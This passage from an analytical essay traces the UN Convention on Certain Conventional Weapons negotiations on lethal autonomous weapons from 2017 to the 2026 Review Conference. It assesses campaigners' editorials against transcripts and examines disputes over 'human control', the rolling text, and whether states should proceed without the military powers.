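| (i) Policy should not treat the technology as human | A useful reminder |
| (j) Policy should not hamper peaceful technology | Greatly exaggerates the danger |
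| (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework | States could have written "the" appropriate framework and did not |

Moyes dismissed the first principle partly because no state had ever argued that IHL did not apply. That is true, but the sentence was still contentious. The CCW Report for 17 November 2017 shows that China had tried to delete it.

Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, gave the harshest verdict of these years. States had adopted the report at 3.08 in the morning without the words "human control". France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States had objected to every reference to the term. Acheson pointed out that France's armed forces minister had used it favourably a few months earlier.

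The chair's 2018 summary supports Acheson's view that the objectors were a minority. It records that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept", while some saw difficulties with it. But the editorial leaves out that the 2019 report referred to human judgement instead. Digital Watch lists among the report's conclusions that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The United States had long preferred the word "judgment" to "control". Delegations had therefore agreed on a human role in the wording the United States preferred. Most wanted more than this, but readers of the editorial would not gather that delegations had agreed on as much as they did.

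Acheson also criticised the process for favouring military powers. Officials projected the text on a screen and tracked the edits when Russia proposed changes to every paragraph, but Ireland and South Africa got no real answer when they asked why a passage on gender and racial bias in algorithms had disappeared, although nobody had objected to it. This favouritism probably follows from the need for consensus, since a chair who needs every state's agreement will spend the most time on the state most likely to refuse. Acheson treats the two as separate problems.

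Others saw the principles as progress. Stop Killer Robots reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, welcomed them but said more work remained. France and Germany, through the Alliance for Multilateralism, a group of states, urged governments to apply them worldwide and expand them. Even Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, had thanked the chair for a "substantive outcome" in November 2018, in *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018). The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, called the 2019 conclusions on IHL "significant" and said much more work could follow. Its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) proposed a fuller catalogue of risks and ways to reduce them. Both papers are hard to reconcile with Acheson's remark in 2018 that Russia and the United States would reject a mandate to do "pretty much anything".

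The principles established that a government cannot blame a machine for what its weapons do, but they do not specify which weapons governments may not build. States also affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Acheson was right that they did not restrict any country's weapons programme, though lawyers could build on them, as the Americans argued.

### The disrupted talks of 2020 and 2021

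The group was supposed to spend 2020 and 2021 turning the principles into recommendations. Because of the pandemic, the June 2020 session was cancelled and the November one postponed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The only session that year, in September, was partly online. Russia stayed away and later insisted that the session had "no official status", according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). The dispute also helped to delay the 2020 annual meeting, and states did not agree on dates for 2021 until April of that year.

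Russia still refused to accept formal meetings that were not fully in person. Delegates therefore held informal consultations online for a few hours a day that summer, as Acheson reported in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* (2021). Formal sessions resumed in August. By September the convention was so short of money that Acheson, in *CCW struggles* (2021), wondered whether states could afford to hold the Review Conference.

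In December, *Good faith and ambition need apply* (Acheson, 2021) blamed a "tiny number of states" for delaying action. The group finished on 8 December without recommending a mandate. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, held India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States responsible, while the Arms Control Association wrote that the experts had reportedly made significant progress towards outlining a ban before "Russia and other opponents" blocked their report.

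The chair's summary of the 2020 talks shows some of that progress. It listed, as a possible element for consensus, a rule that a human operator or commander must exercise judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon and on how its operators use it. This goes further than the 2019 principle on human-machine interaction because it specifies ways for people to keep control. The chair could include it because a summary did not need every state's consent.

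The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December. On its second day, Acheson (2021), in *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference*, described it as a test of whether governments could "live up to the expectations of the global majority". They failed that test. States could not agree to negotiate, and gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to consider proposals and develop possible measures by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch called the lack of a substantive outcome "a wholly inadequate response" in the organisation's *Killer Robots* (2021).

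By then campaigners were using the CCW Report as a reference work. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, by Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, draws states' positions from UN recordings and, in some cases, from the CCW Report's issue of 4 October 2021.

### The reports of 2022 and 2023

The 2022 session lost two days in March to the dispute with Russia and ended in July with a short report. In it, the GGE mainly restated existing law: states are responsible under international law for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, and the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with IHL. The editorials of 2018 and 2019 had criticised the GGE for producing more talks and no restrictions, and the same criticism applies to the 2022 session.

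The options in 2018, though, were a treaty, a declaration, further work on existing law, and no new legal measures. The 2022 list added an approach that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others on the basis of IHL. This gave states that had called a full ban premature something more specific to discuss.

CCW states specified an "in-person format" for the next sessions, according to a draft of the group's report (United Nations, 2023). Russia had been demanding this since 2020. The GGE met in March and May 2023, and its conclusions were more practical than any before. Digital Watch reports that, under these conclusions, states should limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations. They must also train the weapon's operators adequately and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law.

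The last rule largely repeated the 2019 report, which had already ruled out using a weapon incapable of lawful use. The limits on targets and time were an advance because they came closer to the control over individual attacks that Article 36 had asked for in 2014. But the summary gives no maximum duration, so each government could still set its own.

In November 2023 CCW states told the group to keep working and to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". In earlier mandates they had asked for options, recommendations or possible measures. Now they asked for the contents of a particular document, but added "without prejudging its nature" so that states wanting a treaty and states wanting a declaration could both agree to the mandate.

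## Reports on a draft instrument: the rolling text and the 2026 decision

The new mandate gave the GGE 30 days of formal meetings over three years. At the first session of 2024, delegations worked from a summary of states' proposals that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had compiled. For the August session he turned the proposals into a draft, the rolling text. Over the next two years delegations commented on it and he revised it, sometimes overnight.

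The mandate was only for "elements of an instrument". France reminded colleagues in September 2026 that the text was a compilation of elements that could later go into a treaty, not a treaty itself. In den Bosch divided the text into five numbered boxes so that delegations could argue about one subject at a time.

| Box | Subject | A provision in the version of 18 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I | What counts as a LAWS | A weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of its targets |
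| II | Existing law | IHL places duties on states and people, not on machines |
| III | Prohibitions and requirements | No use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires |
| IV | Precautions over the weapon's life | Legal reviews, realistic testing, measures against bias |
| V | Responsibility | States must investigate incidents that may have violated IHL |

Diplomats from Australia, the Philippines, Brazil and Switzerland led the discussion of Boxes II to V in pairs. In *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm*, Varella (2025) lists both pairs as leading Boxes II and V, but one pair presumably led III and IV.

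Each version of the rolling text is dated, which helps anyone checking the CCW Report. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a full text from November 2024, partial revisions from two consecutive days in March 2025, another full text from May and three short papers from September. The UN's page for 2026 adds the versions of December 2025 and June 2026, then the draft report of 7 July that incorporated them. The December text opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a state could let a paragraph pass in March and still reject it in September.

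### August 2024: four definitions in a week

The first editorial on the rolling text, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024), appeared in Vol. 12, No. 3, dated 5 September 2024. Varella reports that delegations spent most of the August session on the definition and that in den Bosch produced four versions of it. Varella thought each version was weaker than the last, and wrote that most states in the room "seemed to share" that view. Panama and Costa Rica said they had not been part of the consultations behind the fourth. Panama also complained that this version dropped the phrase "nominal human input", which most of the room had supported. The phrase would presumably have covered a weapon whose operator does little more than press a button to confirm the machine's choice.

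A second dispute concerned a paragraph requiring the effects of these weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Russia wanted to delete it, arguing that these were not legal categories, and the United States said that IHL did not require them. Varella concluded that if Russia does not agree to something, "it can never be adopted". The later history of this paragraph supports that conclusion. Observers complained in January 2026 that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. All four requirements were back in the July draft, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), but the final report left them out again.

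India, Israel, Russia and the United States argued for keeping to wording the group had already agreed. Pakistan replied that if the group only wanted to readopt its old conclusions, it could have done so on the first day and gone home. In March 2026 Pakistan explained how some of the old wording had come about. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate recalled sitting until one or two in the morning in 2023, when "we ended up deleting almost everything from the report". Pakistan wants a treaty, so it is not neutral, but its account matches what the CCW Report's editorials had long said about late-night bargaining.

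The editorial was less successful as a forecast. Varella thought the group "couldn't be further away from agreeing to a meaningful outcome", but two years later it agreed on a full set of elements. Varella also urged the UN General Assembly to order negotiations before the end of 2024, but the Assembly instead arranged two days of informal consultations in New York.

### 2025: forty-two states, or forty-four

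In a preview of the March 2025 session, Varella complained that the group had spent too much time restating existing law in Box II and too little on prohibitions and regulations, which most states considered the core of the text. The complaint is fair, although China had objected in 2017 even to a sentence applying IHL to these weapons.

On the last day of the September session, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 states, declaring that they were prepared to start negotiating in the CCW from the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will reported this a week later in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). The statement called the text a "sufficient basis" for negotiating an instrument, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*.

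The annual meeting of CCW states in November lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, so the statement reached it only as a working paper. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, lists the endorsers. There are 44, probably because two states signed on after September. They include Germany, Italy, Pakistan, Sweden and also France, although it had objected to the words "human control" in 2019. China, India, Israel, Russia, Türkiye, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States are not on the list.

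This list is better evidence than the CCW Report's earlier tallies because each state put its name to a specific sentence. For the earlier tallies, Acheson had to infer governments' positions from speeches and sometimes got them wrong. But the states on this list did not commit to the ban that WILPF wants by endorsing that sentence. The rolling text would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with IHL and regulate the rest, and it contains no prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

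### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

By 2024 the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" where campaigners would have written "meaningful human control". The phrase includes both "judgement", which the United States preferred, and "control", which it resisted. "Context-appropriate" also addresses the American point that no single level of control suits every weapon.

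According to Digital Watch, the 2024 rolling text would prohibit systems that operate without such control and judgement. But delegations did not agree on what the phrase required. In March 2025, in den Bosch asked them whether control had to be direct. In May he circulated a background paper on the question, and Human Rights Watch (2025) welcomed the paper. Eleven European states submitted a paper on the "human element", while eleven other states, including the United Kingdom and the United States, submitted draft articles based on IHL.

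The December 2025 version mostly treats control as something that people arrange in advance. It says that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. They should also ensure that it can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that destroyed itself after an hour could meet this condition even if its operator could not call it back.

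Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that in den Bosch also moved the phrase from Box II to Box III in that version, explaining that Box II covered existing IHL and Box III covered obligations specific to autonomous weapons. He thus kept the requirement but in effect conceded that control is not a term of existing IHL. A few observers at the January consultation wanted the text to go further and say that humans must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions. Some also objected to a clause that let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch had taken the clause from the Convention on Cluster Munitions but, as one participant noted, left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

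Varella (2026), in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*, the article on the March session, says that even after the phrase was moved, "some delegations" still opposed human control because it was not part of existing IHL. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, not whether the word already appears in IHL. Pakistan's argument is stronger if the aim is a new instrument, since states would hardly need one to repeat rules they already have. But the objection is decisive for a government that wants only to restate existing law.

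The United States proposed replacing the phrase with "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith and care describe how a person decides to use a weapon, not whether that person can control it. A commander could decide carefully and in good faith to launch a weapon that nobody could then limit or recall. Many delegations called the American wording insufficient.

Varella connected the proposal with a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. When the company refused to change them, the government designated it a "supply chain risk". Varella wrote that this hostility towards companies that set limits "provides context" for the American refusal to accept "human control". The hostility cannot explain the refusal,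 because the United States had resisted the word "control" since at least 2016.

Varella quotes a contract from the same weeks as the dispute. In it, OpenAI, a rival company, reportedly agreed that its models would not direct autonomous weapons on their own wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no law requires human control, that clause restricts the military only as far as its own policy does.

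Support for negotiating on the basis of the text rose from over 40 states to over 70 during the March session, after a group of African states joined. Varella wrote that the vast majority of states would accept nothing less than human control. The United Nations transcript of the last afternoon confirms the article's quotations from Belgium, including its warning about a "consensus spree" of deletions. The transcript also shows that Belgium suggested writing the report so that it preserved the text without requiring every delegation to endorse every word, which Varella left out.

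In September, in den Bosch sent the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening meeting, so the public recordings do not show how delegations settled them. According to the UN's automatic transcripts, he and Türkiye both afterwards used the phrase "control and human judgement", and neither said "context-appropriate". In the December text, "human" described both control and judgement, but in the new word order it may describe only judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) nevertheless says the report affirms that "human control and judgment" are required.

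The United States did not get its March wording, and "control" stayed in the text, but how much the word requires is unsettled. Türkiye recorded its understanding that the formula sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Russia told a preparatory meeting a few days later that human control was important but that each state should choose what form it takes.

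### The September 2026 report

In *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, Reaching Critical Will promised subscribers a CCW Report on the last GGE session and on the Review Conference. No issue on either meeting had been found by early December 2026, so the evidence on both comes from UN transcripts, campaigners, governments and journalists.

Sources give different dates for the GGE's report. In den Bosch said that the group adopted it on Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. The dates differ because, as the United Nations transcript of Friday's session shows, in den Bosch proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction by which a meeting that runs past midnight is treated as ending on its last scheduled day.

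He called the outcome "a monumental result" when he presented it to the preparatory meeting, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. States had agreed by consensus on a definition, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, the human role, ways of reducing risk, and accountability. Human Rights Watch called the same report "significantly watered down" and said it had lost references to the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, international law other than IHL, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Both descriptions are accurate, and Human Rights Watch still thought that enough remained to start negotiations.

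Some cuts came very late. On Thursday 3 September in den Bosch explained that he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful weapons, the United Nations transcript shows. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Switzerland then called the draft a "minimum substantive basis", and Brazil said any further dilution would be "untenable". Armenia welcomed the safeguards on reliability still in the draft. A day and a half later the references to reliability were gone, and none of the three states had blocked the report. Austria told the preparatory meeting that "a few delegations" had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states responsible.

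The ICRC and the campaigners could use the resulting definition. Before the adoption, in den Bosch read into the record an interpretation that a system counts if it can select and engage targets without human intervention, whatever its designers intended. The definition seems to exclude a weapon sent against one particular formation that its users have identified, but it covers a weapon that looks for any member of a class of targets, such as tanks, and chooses among them.

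Türkiye joined the consensus but said that the elements created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument, while Austria wanted such an instrument to be based on them. The group avoided the conflict by recommending that the Review Conference consider and endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

### The Seventh Review Conference

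By then 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority (70) of the 128 high contracting parties. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks in 2027 to produce a draft protocol, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, Løvold reported. Halfway through the conference, the campaign counted again and found 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

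In the early hours of 21 November, states agreed that the GGE would elaborate an instrument by 2028, but not to negotiate a protocol. They left the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explained in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

The Swiss news service Swissinfo reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) that the United States was among the states that had opposed a mandate for a binding ban, and that Stop Killer Robots considered the outcome the lowest common denominator. The article also quoted the Swiss foreign ministry, which welcomed "a significant step forward", though a Swiss ambassador had presided over the conference. The ministry has a point about the wording, because the GGE now has to draft an instrument and not only its elements, but any one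 state can still block a recommendation to make that instrument binding.

### Whether to go ahead without the military powers

Varella argued in 2024 that the CCW treats consensus as a veto, which lets a small minority dictate the rules however many states agree. Formally, every state has this veto, and Brazil could have blocked the September report just as Russia could. But blocking agreement suits governments that want no new rules, because none follow when talks fail. A government that wants rules has to choose between a weak text and no text, and it usually accepts the weak one.

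This explains the September deletions well, but it is a weaker explanation of what happened in the General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution that only encouraged "further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots was disappointed, and described the resolution as an attempt to support the GGE's work without prejudging it. Many governments that wanted a treaty evidently still preferred to pursue it in the CCW, where the military powers take part.

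Their reason is the main argument for consensus. A treaty without China, Russia and the United States would leave many of the most advanced weapons unregulated, and its members might face enemies who had accepted no limits. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes this worry about a "less conscientious enemy". Brazil, a leading supporter of negotiations, told the August 2024 session that "the participation of all major stakeholders" was an advantage of the GGE, but that this was no excuse for delay. It said states should explore every avenue to the best possible instrument, with the most members, as soon as possible. Those aims conflict, because a treaty concluded sooner would probably include fewer military powers.

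Supporters of going ahead answer that rules can affect even states that reject them. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that states that still value international law should make the rules anyway, to protect its principles and civilians in war. The briefing asserts this effect but doesn't demonstrate it. The nearest precedent is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which was negotiated outside the CCW and has not been joined by China, Russia or the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons could at least bind some significant arms producers, since France, Germany, Italy and Sweden all endorsed the 2025 statement.

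States that want to go ahead might be able to do so within the CCW. According to the same briefing, Article 8 of the convention allows any state or group of states to propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General. If a majority of the high contracting parties (at least 65) agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 parties that had backed negotiations by September would be enough for a majority, but they had not said that they would negotiate over the objections of Russia and the United States. The briefing does not cover how such a conference would adopt a text.

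The General Assembly can decide by vote, and it can also consider a wider range of issues than the CCW. In 2024 Israel defended the word "lethal" in the definition because dropping it might bring law enforcement into the debate, which Israel considered outside the CCW's mandate. Austria answered that armed forces would not be the only users of these systems, and Amnesty International said that weapons regularly pass from the battlefield to police and border forces. The Assembly could address those uses, as well as human rights law, which Austria and others had tried to bring into the CCW talks.

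The argument for waiting also holds only if the military powers might eventually accept binding rules. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the GGE should remain "a forum for discussions". If Russia keeps that position until 2028, the CCW cannot produce a treaty that includes it, and supporters of binding rules will have to choose between a treaty without Russia and a non-binding text.
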